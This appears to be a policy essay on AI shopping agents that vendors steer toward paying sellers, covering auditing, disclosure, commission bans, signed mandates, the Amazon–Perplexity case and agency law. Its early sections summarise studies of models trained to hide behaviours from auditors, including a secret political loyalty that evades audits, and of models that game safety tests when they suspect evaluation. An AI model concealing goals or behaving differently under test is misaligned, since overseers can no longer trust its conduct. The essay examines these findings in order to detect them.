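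*AuditBench* covers more cases, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess, then let an AI auditor investigate each one and make ten guesses. When the auditor could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the most effective extra tool, which used another AI to write many varied opening passages for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less effective, and some did worse than chat alone. The auditor's success rate averaged only 22% across the tools on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been trained not to confess by the more effective of two methods.

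Some of those behaviours resemble steering. The auditor reliably detected models that promoted themselves in ordinary conversation by chatting with them. It rarely detected a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the auditor could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been trained. The same technique might expose an agent that steers only wealthy travellers.

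The least encouraging results come from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), in which Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage harmful acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of conversations with such users and almost never in others.

| Audit | What the auditors had | Success rate |
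|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chat, training data and internal tools, one AI auditor | 13% |
| Anthropic | The same, many AI auditors combined | 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best prompting tool | 58% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared prompts, politician unknown | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared prompts, politician known | 0–17%, depending on method and model |

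These rates come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. An AI monitor could pick out the planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms than when the examples were common.

An auditor looking for commercial steering already knows the likely beneficiaries, who are the vendor and its partners. Steering also has to happen often to earn much money, whereas an agent with a political loyalty might do its harm in a single conversation. Counting how often an agent's choices favor the vendor or its partners is therefore a more promising way to find commercial steering than searching the model for a hidden loyalty.

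### Models that suspect a test

All tests of an agent rely on it behaving the same way with real users. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in recognising tests. This matters for shopping because many companies build their products on downloadable Chinese models.

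Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

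At least one newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

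Neither experiment involved commissions, but both suggest that simulated shoppers should sound like ordinary customers and never mention sponsorship. This precaution is less important when a fixed formula ranks the hotels, because a formula cannot detect a test. However, the vendor could write software to recognise test accounts, which might be new, ask many similar questions and never complete a purchase. The Justice Department alleges that Google did something comparable by designing a pricing feature on AdX so that Project Poirot's test of exchanges would not detect it. Records of real purchases avoid both problems because they involve no test.

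### Would these methods have caught Google?

Google's second bid and Project Bernanke are useful test cases for these methods because the Justice Department has described both in detail. The claims about how they affected advertisers remain allegations.

| Method | Second bid | Project Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices with another buying tool | Might raise suspicion, but not show the cause | Probably not |
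| Coordinated test by several advertisers | Yes, with enough auctions | Might raise suspicion |
| Advertisers' own records | No | No |
| Advertisers' and publishers' records, matched by impression | No | Yes |
| Full log of bids and prices | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection of the bidding code | Yes | Yes |

Two advertisers could have tested for the second bid without Google's help. In the earlier example, Google Ads' clients value an impression at CPMs of $5 and $4, and the best outside bid is $2. The $4 client could switch its campaign off on randomly chosen days. The $5 client should then pay $2.01 every day if the tool enters only one bid, but $4.01 on the days when the other campaign is running if the tool enters two. In practice, another Google Ads customer would often have taken the missing client's place, so the advertisers would have needed very many auctions or an audience that few others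 wanted. They would also have needed to suspect a second bid in the first place.

An advertiser could have tested for Bernanke by bidding against itself. Suppose it values an impression at a CPM of $1.00 in Google Ads and bids $1.10 for it through another company's tool. The $1.10 bid should win, but under Bernanke, Google Ads might bid $1.20 and win instead. However, the $1.00 figure depends on how many clicks Google expects. Google did not show advertisers that estimate, so it could have replied that it expected more clicks.

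Matching both sides' records for each impression would have given stronger evidence. Each side's figures would have looked normal on their own, but together they would have shown that Google's margins were uneven even though its average fee was ordinary. This would not have exposed the second bid, because the accounts would still have balanced.

A full log would have shown both practices, but only if it included the bids Google Ads made for its other clients. An advertiser's own entry might show a value of $1.00 and a price of $0.83, which looks like a saving. The losing client's entry would show that Google Ads itself had entered the bid that set the price.

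Google's engineers had written both practices as explicit rules, so an inspector with the code would not have needed the tools for finding hidden objectives. The inspector could have seen that Google Ads sent two bids to AdX and one to other companies' exchanges, and asked Google why.

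## What could prevent a vendor from steering its agent?

A law, a contract or a careful user can affect four things: the vendor's motive, its conduct, what the user knows, and who controls the agent. No single measure prevents all steering. A ban on commissions, for example, does not stop a vendor from steering users toward its own goods.

| Approach | Example | What it removes | Main cost | Main way round it |
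|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the motive | Ban on payments from sellers | The gain from a steered choice | Users have to pay for the agent | Payments under another name |
| Restrict conduct | Equal treatment in rankings | Open favouritism | Years of supervision | Neutral-looking criteria that suit the vendor |
| Inform the user | Commission shown beside each option | The user's ignorance of the motive | More for the user to read | Vague wording or harder selling |
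| Give the user control | Agent the user pays for and runs | The vendor's power over the agent | Money, skill and time | Shops that refuse outside agents |

### Banning commissions

A ban on commissions would make the size of *w* irrelevant in the earlier model of a hotel booking, where the agent adds *w* times the commission to each hotel's score. A regulator could enforce the ban largely from the vendor's accounts, without understanding the AI model. The ban would not undo a preference the AI model had already learned from being rewarded for revenue, so the vendor might also have to retrain it.

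Britain banned commissions on investment advice under its Retail Distribution Review, most of whose rules took effect at the end of 2012, according to the trade paper Investment Executive. Advisers then had to charge their clients instead.

Critics argue that the ban deprived people with modest savings of advice. Suppose it costs an adviser £250 to help somebody invest £10,000. A 3% commission brings in £300, and the saver never sees a bill. After a ban, the adviser has to charge the £250 openly, and the saver may decide to go without advice, even though the commission cost more.

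There is certainly a gap in who gets financial advice. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that the average client had more than £150,000 under advice. Of the adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 54%, or about 8.4 million people, had received no formal help with investment decisions in the past year, and 37% kept all of their investable money in cash.

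It is much less clear whether the ban caused this. The number of adults who had received advice in the past year rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million in 2020, and the share who were satisfied with it rose from 48% to 56%. But both years came after the ban, so we can't infer the ban's effect from these increases. Investment Executive reports that the number of advisers grew by about 4% from 35,000 in 2012, but this count misses anyone who left earlier because the ban was coming. The most common reason people gave for not seeking full advice was that they did not think they needed it. The authority also blamed weak competition, which put little pressure on firms to offer something cheaper.

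An AI agent costs far less per user than a human adviser, so a ban should price out fewer people. If a free user brings in $24 a year, a vendor could replace that income by charging $2 a month. Some people would still refuse to pay, and a low price doesn't guarantee that people will use a service. Only 1.3% of British adults had used an automated investment service in the year before the authority's research, partly because people were wary of unfamiliar brands.

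A vendor could evade a ban on commissions by charging hotels for data connections, "partner support" or advertising, and giving better treatment to those that bought the most. To prevent this, a ban would have to cover any benefit to the vendor that depends on users' choices, whatever the vendor calls it. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), a theoretical paper on advice, notes that the British and Dutch bans apply only to some types of financial adviser. If a ban covered only some types of AI agent, vendors would have a reason to describe their agents as something else.

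One milder rule would let vendors keep some income from sellers but require them to charge every seller the same flat fee. If every hotel paid $10 a booking, the vendor would have no reason to prefer one paying hotel to another, because in Inderst and Ottaviani's formula only the difference between commissions biases the advice. The agent might still overlook hotels that refused to pay, or encourage a booking when the user would do better to stay at home.

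The vendor could also pass its commissions on to the user in full. In the earlier example, hotel A would then be worth $42 to the user and hotel B $50, so the agent would be right to book B. The vendor would need to charge a subscription or a flat fee instead.

These measures don't help when the vendor owns the shop, because it profits from its own goods rather than from someone else's payments. Only putting the agent and the shop under separate owners would remove that motive. The US court declined to order this kind of separation in the Google case, but US airlines once carried one out voluntarily.

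### Airline reservation systems

In the 1980s, American travellers mostly bought flights through travel agents, who searched for them on *computer reservation systems* owned by airlines. American Airlines owned Sabre, which had 43% of the systems' revenue, and United was the main owner of Apollo, which had 32%, according to *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988), testimony to Congress from its auditing office, the GAO.

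Before 1984, every airline-owned reservation system ranked its owner's flights above those of rivals, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). A screen showed only about seven flights, and travel agents were most likely to book the one at the top. A traveller could end up on a worse flight because neither they nor their agent had seen the better one.

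Rules that took effect in November 1984 prohibited airline reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank or select flights. They also required the systems to charge every airline the same fee each time a travel agent booked one of its flights. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator at the time, had concluded that neither travel agents nor rival airlines could stop the bias themselves.

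The ban applied only to a system's main screen, so some owners soon got around it by adding biased secondary screens. The department later persuaded them to stop, and in 1992 it wrote a ban on such screens into its rules.

Neutral-looking criteria were harder to deal with. Apollo's formula did not use airlines' names, but it relied heavily on how close a flight's departure was to the time the traveller had asked for. Suppose a traveller wants to leave at 9:00. A connecting service leaves at 9:05 and takes six and a half hours, and a one-stop flight with no change of plane leaves at 9:40 and takes five. The formula favours the connecting service, although the other flight arrives almost an hour earlier. Apollo's main American owners, United and US Airways, ran many connecting services through their hubs, while the airlines that complained, Alaska and Midwest Express, did not.

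American Airlines had a similar interest in the criteria. It asked for other systems to give less weight to total journey time, and its internal documents showed that using journey time tended to push its own flights down the screen.

The department responded with two more rules in December 1997, 13 years after the original ban. Every system had to offer a display that did not favour connections on a single airline, and every display had to give weight to journey time or prefer flights without a change of plane. The department postponed a broader rule that would have required all ranking criteria to be rationally related to what travellers wanted. It had earlier doubted that any single way of ranking flights was best, and a regulator would have the same difficulty deciding how an AI agent should weigh breakfast against a longer walk.

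Equal fees did little to restrain the owners either. According to the GAO, United and American complied by setting uniform fees that meant overall increases of as much as 264% for Apollo and 600% for Sabre, though some airlines paid less than before. By 1988 the fees were about double the cost of a booking, even with a reasonable profit counted in that cost. An owner could charge itself the same high fee it charged other airlines because the money stayed within the group. An AI vendor would likewise lose nothing by charging its own shop the same 4% as outside merchants.

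Ranking rules also could not remove every advantage the system gave the airline that owned it. A travel agent might find it easier and more reliable to get information and make bookings on the owner's flights than on a rival's, because of how the system connected to each airline's computers. The GAO describes these differences as hard to observe. The two largest vendors considered their effect minimal but said they were working to eliminate them.

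The owners estimated that having a system raised their airline revenue by 9 to 24% before the ban and, Rezendes reports, by 9 to 15% after it. The Department of Transportation attributed the remaining advantage to a "halo effect", the business an airline gained from its close relationship with the agents who used its system. Some of that may have been ordinary goodwill. Long contracts also helped the owners, because travel agencies that left early had to pay heavy damages. In 1986 only 1,107 of 24,693 agencies switched systems. The ban probably reduced the worst favouritism, but the owners kept much of what they had gained from controlling the systems.

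### Why the airline rules ended

By 2004 the American airlines had sold their reservations systems, and travellers were buying more tickets on the internet. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules for these systems in January and the ban on biased displays in July. The department reasoned that once airlines no longer owned the systems, the companies running them had much less reason to favour one airline over its rivals.

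A reservation system that no airline owns could still sell favourable treatment. Amadeus and Sabre asked the Department of Transportation to let them sell better positions on the screen, and the Justice Department expected biased displays to follow. The Department of Transportation accepted that this might happen, so it kept the ban on biased displays for another six months to give the industry time to prepare. An AI agent that is independent of every shop could also take payments to favour some sellers, so separating agents from sellers works best together with a limit on those payments.

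The department's account of market power also applies closely to AI agents. The systems competed hard for travel agencies, and none had half the market. Each still had power over airlines, because most agencies used a single system, and an airline that left a system lost bookings from the agencies that used it. Travel agencies did not pay the booking fees, so they had no reason to choose the system with the lowest fees. The systems used the airlines' fees to pay agencies bonuses for signing up. If most people use only one AI agent, a vendor could similarly charge hotels high commissions and use the money to keep the agent free. Vendors would compete fiercely for users, but this would not protect the hotels, which would pass at least some of the cost on to travellers.

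### Rules for agents, internal barriers and monitors

A ban on ranking by identity would be harder to enforce on an AI agent than on a screen of seven flights, since the agent can also favour a hotel through its wording or by never searching for the alternative. Regulating the result, by making the paired test a legal standard, would make more sense. The test would probably miss a formula like Apollo's, however, because Apollo's criteria used real features of the flights. A regulator would have to ask separately why the vendor had chosen those features.

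A vendor can also keep the people who sell advertising apart from those who build the agent. OpenAI does some of this by running ads and answers on separate systems, and financial firms have long had to keep similar barriers ("Chinese walls") between departments. A barrier prevents an advertising manager from asking the agent's developers for a favour, but it doesn't stop executives from choosing the version of the agent that earns the most. To prevent that, the vendor would have to make release decisions without revenue figures and keep the agent team's bonuses independent of sales.

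Someone outside the company has to check that it isn't steering its agent. The judge in the Google case appointed a monitor and a technical committee for six years, which suggests how much effort this takes. The rules for airline reservation systems needed several rounds of revision over two decades, even though any travel agent could see the systems' displays.

### Telling users about commissions

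A vendor can easily disclose its conflict of interest, and doing so leaves the choice to the user, but disclosure may also make the advice worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and $24 when they had to reveal it.

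The people receiving the advice became more sceptical when they knew about the conflict. They guessed about $6 less than the adviser suggested, compared with $3 less when the conflict was secret. But disclosure still left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off, because the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4 and the average guess rose from about $17 to $18.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the other person had been warned, or may have exaggerated to make up for how much they expected that person to discount their advice. The second explanation can apply to an AI agent even if it has no sense of moral licence. If users start to distrust recommendations with a commission label, and the vendor trains the agent on completed bookings, training will favour whatever wording overcomes the distrust.

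In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel more pressure to follow advice once they knew the adviser stood to gain, because refusing seemed unhelpful or rude. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Perhaps few users worry about disappointing software, but a free-cancellation period would still help them.

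*Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sah and Loewenstein, is more favourable to disclosure. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment had no such choice, but a vendor can turn down commissions, and a rule that makes it display every one gives it a reason to do so. On this evidence, disclosure may do more by discouraging vendors from accepting commissions than by changing what users choose.

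Disclosure may also lead people to conclusions its designers did not expect. US firms have to give ordinary investors a short form that explains how they charge. The regulator did not design it to promote either investment advisers or broker-dealers. In *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships* (2022), about 21% of participants switched from preferring an adviser, who typically charges a percentage of the client's assets, to preferring a broker-dealer after reading the form. Part of the shift came from learning about the adviser's fee. But learning that both professionals had an incentive to sell products that earned them more also moved people towards broker-dealers, although it gave them no obvious reason to prefer either. A broker may well be cheaper for somebody who seldom trades, so the switch was not necessarily a mistake, but it does not show that disclosure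 improved decisions.

Labels made little difference in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A more useful disclosure would tell the user what they would give up: "We earn $14 from this hotel. The runner-up pays us $2 and is ten minutes closer." The vendor would have to show this before booking, because a user who learns about the commission from the receipt can only cancel.

### Agents that users pay for or run themselves

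A subscription protects the user from steering only if the contract also rules out payments from sellers.

A subscription may not be worth the money just to avoid steering. If each steered purchase costs the user $4, a subscription of $240 a year pays for itself only if it prevents 60 of them. A household that makes 100 purchases a year would break even only if the agent would otherwise have steered 60% of them, which is an extreme rate. The subscription is easier to justify for large purchases, such as insurance or a car, where one bad choice can cost hundreds of dollars.

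A user can go further by running the agent on their own computer with an *open-weight model*, which anybody can download. This removes almost all of the vendor's control, because no company can then insert an instruction to favour its partners or suddenly change the agent. The user needs suitable hardware and a fair amount of skill.

Such an agent can still favour certain brands or whatever is at the top of a page, and its search tools can return advertisements. But the user can replace the model or the tools, and can run the same request through two models to see whether a preference comes from one of them.

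Users who would never run their own model could still benefit from an easy way to switch agents. If steering costs a user $30 a year, and switching takes three hours of re-entering preferences, payment details and past purchases, a user who values an hour at $20 would need two years to recover the $60 worth of time. If they could transfer their history in ten minutes, they would need about six weeks. European data protection law already gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they have provided, but this generally excludes what a company has inferred about them, which may be the most valuable part of what an agent holds.

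A portable history also carries over old mistakes, such as a false note that the user likes a chain that paid commissions. Users therefore need to be able to read and correct the file as well as move it.

### What a signed authorisation proves

When an agent spends money, the shop and the card company need to know that the user allowed it. Google announced the *Agent Payments Protocol* in September 2025 as a common way to prove this. It relies on *digital signatures*. The user's device signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly those words.

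The protocol calls the signed statements *mandates*, and there are two ways to use them for a purchase:

1. If the user is present, the agent finds a product and shows the user a basket. The user signs a *cart mandate* with the exact items and price.
2. If the user is away, they sign an *intent mandate* beforehand, which sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The agent may complete the purchase when an offer meets them.

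A separate payment mandate tells the card company that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

These records are good evidence in a dispute over what the user authorized. If the agent pays $300 when the user signed for $250, the user can show that it exceeded the limit. If the user signed for $250 and later denies it, the hotel can produce the mandate. Changing the terms after signing makes the signature invalid.

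Signed mandates are poor evidence of loyalty. Suppose the user signs an intent mandate for a hotel near the conference centre at no more than $250. Hotels A and B both qualify, and the agent books B because B pays the vendor more. Every signature is valid and the agent has kept within its limits, but the mandate does not record that hotel A existed. Even a cart mandate shows only that the user approved the basket in front of them, which a steered user would also do. It may help the vendor, who can point to the user's signature if they complain, although whether such consent excuses the vendor is a separate legal question.

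A more precise mandate gives the agent less discretion. "The cheapest room within ten minutes' walk that I can cancel" rules out hotel B in most cases. But to check whether the agent obeyed, somebody would need to know which rooms were available at the time.

### Compulsory decision records

That information would have to come from a decision log. A vendor has little reason to keep a log that could be used as evidence against it, so a law would probably have to require one. The log would need to list the options and their commissions, the services the agent searched, the standing instructions in force and the model version.

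Storing a record of each choice would cost little. At 20 kilobytes each, a billion records would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Privacy is a much more serious problem. Vendors could keep the records encrypted, show users their own entries, and give a regulator or an approved auditor access to samples.

A vendor could also rewrite the log before an inspection. To make such changes detectable, it could calculate a *hash* of each day's records, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters a single entry, and send it to an outside body that evening. An auditor could later recalculate the hash and compare the two. A match would prove that the log has not changed since that day, but not that it was complete or accurate to begin with.

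The signed mandate fixes the user's terms before the search begins, so the vendor cannot redefine them later, and the decision record shows what the agent did. With both, an auditor could count how often the agent passed over a cheaper option that met those terms.

### Amazon and the agents it shuts out

A loyal agent is of little use if the largest shops refuse to deal with it. Amazon has been trying to keep outside agents away, and its dispute with the AI company Perplexity has become the main test of whether it can.

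Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. In October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and told it to identify its agents and stop entering the Amazon store covertly, in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity replied that users have a right to choose their own agents, and that companies should not push users towards other technology "to deliver more ad revenue" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

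In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent, based on federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on how the technology works. Perplexity's Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the shopper was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

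The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The decision is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts. A court might treat an agent differently if it logged in from its vendor's own servers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the software company does, without a clear line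 for when the company itself is acting.

The court's description of a tool only partly fits Perplexity's agent. The shopper gives the order, but Perplexity's servers determine every click, so the company can still steer the agent toward its own interests. An agent that ran entirely on the user's machine would fit the description much better and would have the strongest claim to protection under this ruling.

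The court also noted that Amazon remains free to control access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that now relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. The case is now back in the district court, which had not ruled on the contract claims when Amazon filed. Those claims could be awkward for shoppers, because they are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms.

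Amazon has some good reasons for caution. It complains that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

But a restaurant does not usually run a rival delivery app. PPC Land reports that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and began testing Buy For Me, a feature that buys goods from other companies' websites. Amazon also objects that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. If it keeps those agents out, its customers will have only Amazon's own agent to help them choose.

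One of the expired airline rules dealt with this problem by requiring an airline that owned a large part of a reservation system to offer its flights through competing systems as fully as through its own, provided the terms were commercially reasonable. A similar rule would let Amazon require agents to identify themselves and protect passwords, but not let it reserve its shop for Rufus. A shop that can recognise an agent can also show it higher prices, so the rule would have to cover prices as well as access.

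### Small vendors and dominant ones

The Justice Department told the airline regulator that special rules should apply only when a company has substantial and lasting market power that is likely to harm consumers or restrict competition, and when the rules would work without costing too much. That is a sensible limit on the most expensive measures. A monitor that costs $5 million a year would cost a vendor with a billion users half a cent per user, but it would cost a vendor with 10,000 users $500 per user and force it to close. Forced separation and compulsory access for outside agents also make sense only for a company that users or sellers cannot easily avoid. The airline systems showed that such a company can have much less than half the market.

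Small vendors can manage disclosure beside each recommendation, signed mandates and a standard decision record, especially with shared software. They can also promise to take no money from sellers, which might win them customers if they publish accounts to back it up. A ban on commissions for all vendors would protect an honest newcomer from rivals that seem free because hotels pay for them. But a large company could still give its agent away using money from its other businesses, which the newcomer could not do. Equal flat fees would leave small vendors a source of income, with much less reason to steer.

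## What duty of loyalty should a vendor-operated agent carry?

A vendor whose agent makes choices for a user should not let its own gain change those choices unless the user has agreed to that conflict. Human agents already owe their principals at least this duty, but it is uncertain whether the same law binds the companies behind AI agents. Lawmakers in Brussels and Washington have proposed rules that would partly settle this, but neither set is in force.

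### What human agents owe

American judges often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of court-made rules, for the law of agency. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Kleinberger (2011) explains that anyone the law classes as an agent owes a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person they act for.

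Under section 8.01, an agent has a general duty to "act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the role. Section 8.02 forbids taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work, which would cover a hotel's commission. Under section 8.03, the agent may not act as, or for, the other party in a deal with the principal, so an agent could not quietly sell its user the vendor's own goods. Sections 8.04 and 8.05 bar the agent from competing with the principal and from misusing the principal's confidential information, such as the most a traveller would pay.

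An agent can break these rules even if the principal loses nothing. English law is similarly strict. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), a leading case, a broker helped investors buy the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for €211.5 million and took €10 million from the seller without properly telling them. The UK Supreme Court held that the €10 million belonged to the investors, who did not have to show that they had overpaid.

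Section 8.06 of the Restatement lets the principal consent to a conflict if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

In the earlier model of a steered booking, hotel A is worth $40 to the user and pays the vendor $2, while hotel B is worth $36 and pays $14. Booking hotel B therefore earns the vendor $12 more and leaves the user $4 worse off. A line in the terms of service that reads "we may receive payments from partners" describes a type of payment but omits both of these differences, which the user would most want to know before the agent books hotel B.

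Some professions work under permanent conflicts that satisfy conditions like these. In California, an estate agent may act for both the buyer and the seller of a house if both know and agree, but needs the buyer's permission to tell the seller that the buyer would pay more. Florida forbids this double role. An agent there can instead be a "transaction broker", who must deal honestly and keep price limits private but owes neither side undivided loyalty. Florida law presumes this weaker role unless a written agreement says otherwise. AI vendors would presumably like the same default, which leaves it to the customer to ask for a loyal agent.

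American securities brokers may also take money from companies whose interests differ from their customers'. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers to put those customers' interests ahead of their own. Brokers must disclose important conflicts, and their firms must eliminate time-limited contests that reward selling particular securities. Brokers may still earn commissions, and they may send orders to trading firms that pay to receive them, as long as they disclose the payments and seek good prices.

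The trading app Robinhood charged its customers no commission and took such payments. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that it had misled customers about this source of income, and that worse prices had cost them $34.1 million more than they saved in commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. Regulators could calculate the loss because share prices are public and shares of the same stock are interchangeable. Hotel rooms have no similar benchmark, so a "best interest" rule for booking agents would be much harder to enforce.

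### Whether the law reaches an AI vendor

An AI agent cannot owe a duty because software is not a legal person, but the company that runs it can. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. But the chatbot was serving Air Canada's own customers, so the tribunal did not decide whether a vendor is also the user's legal agent.

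DeMott explains in *Disloyal Agents* (2007) that common-law agents have the power to affect their principal's legal relations, for example by making a contract. Broader definitions also count people who use their own judgment for a client, such as architects and garage mechanics. An assistant that only recommends a hotel is more like the mechanic, but one that books the room commits the user to pay for it, which is much closer to common-law agency. The same product could therefore fall outside the common law of agency at the start of a conversation and come under it by the end.

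Vendors may deny in their terms that they are anyone's agent. The denial would help them but might not decide the matter, because under section 1.02 of the Restatement the parties' label is not controlling. A court would look at who agreed to act for whom and who had control. The evidence on control is mixed, since the user gives the order and can cancel it, while the vendor determines how the agent searches, ranks and bargains. A vendor that advertises that its agent "works for you" would find it harder to argue that it never agreed to act for the user.

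Some intermediaries are clearly working for themselves. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers were not *fiduciaries*, people legally required to put someone else's interests first, because they were trying to sell cars at a profit. One customer still won under a separate law against unfair credit relationships. The commission on his loan was 55% of the total charge for credit, and he did not know how large it was.

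Amazon's shopping assistant is in much the same position as the car dealer, because customers know that Amazon sells goods. An assistant that offers to search the whole market has less justification for acting in its operator's interest.

Vendors also have a new reason to call their agents tools. Perplexity regained access to Amazon after an appeals court held that shoppers were using its assistant to reach the site. Perplexity could now argue that a toolmaker owes its customers a working product but not loyalty. However, Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) makes clear that the court was deciding who accesses Amazon's systems under a computer-hacking law, which is a separate question from what a vendor owes its users.

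Several legal scholars want agency law to guide the design of AI agents even where courts have not applied it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that loyalty goes beyond helpfulness, since a conflict of interest can keep a helpful agent from getting its user the best deal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company could violate the principle of loyalty by giving the agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

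*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes a difficulty in comparing AI agents with human agents, who need a duty of loyalty mainly because they are self-interested. Evidence that AI agents are self-interested is limited, though growing. But vendors have interests whether or not their software does, which is a good reason to place the duty on the vendor.

In a policy brief, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposes classing both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. The plan would need action from technical standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress. If a travel site builds an assistant on another company's model, including both companies would prevent each from blaming the other. But it may be unfair to the model's developer, which may know nothing about the site's commissions.

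### Rules that apply whatever the vendor calls itself

The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, whether or not the business is anyone's agent. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU had sold places in rankings it called objective. An AI vendor that promised unbiased recommendations but let commissions affect them would risk the same charge.

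A vendor is harder to accuse of deception if it never promises impartiality and mentions commissions where users can find them. Users also cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence unless the company has broken an existing rule or order. State laws fill part of this gap, as in the Texas-led case against Google.

EU law is more specific about rankings. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that answers a consumer's search may not hide that somebody paid for a higher position. The rule plainly covers a list of hotels, but it is less clear how it applies to an agent that searches out of sight and reports a single booking.

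The EU's platform laws leave gaps too. The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative design applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the older directive covers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from ranking their own services above rivals', but the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that AI agents do not clearly fit any of the act's categories.

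On 11 November 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. Its article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers. On first use, according to Legal 500, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set, or none. If anyone pays the vendor to suggest a purchase, or the vendor has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's approval every time, whatever the setting.

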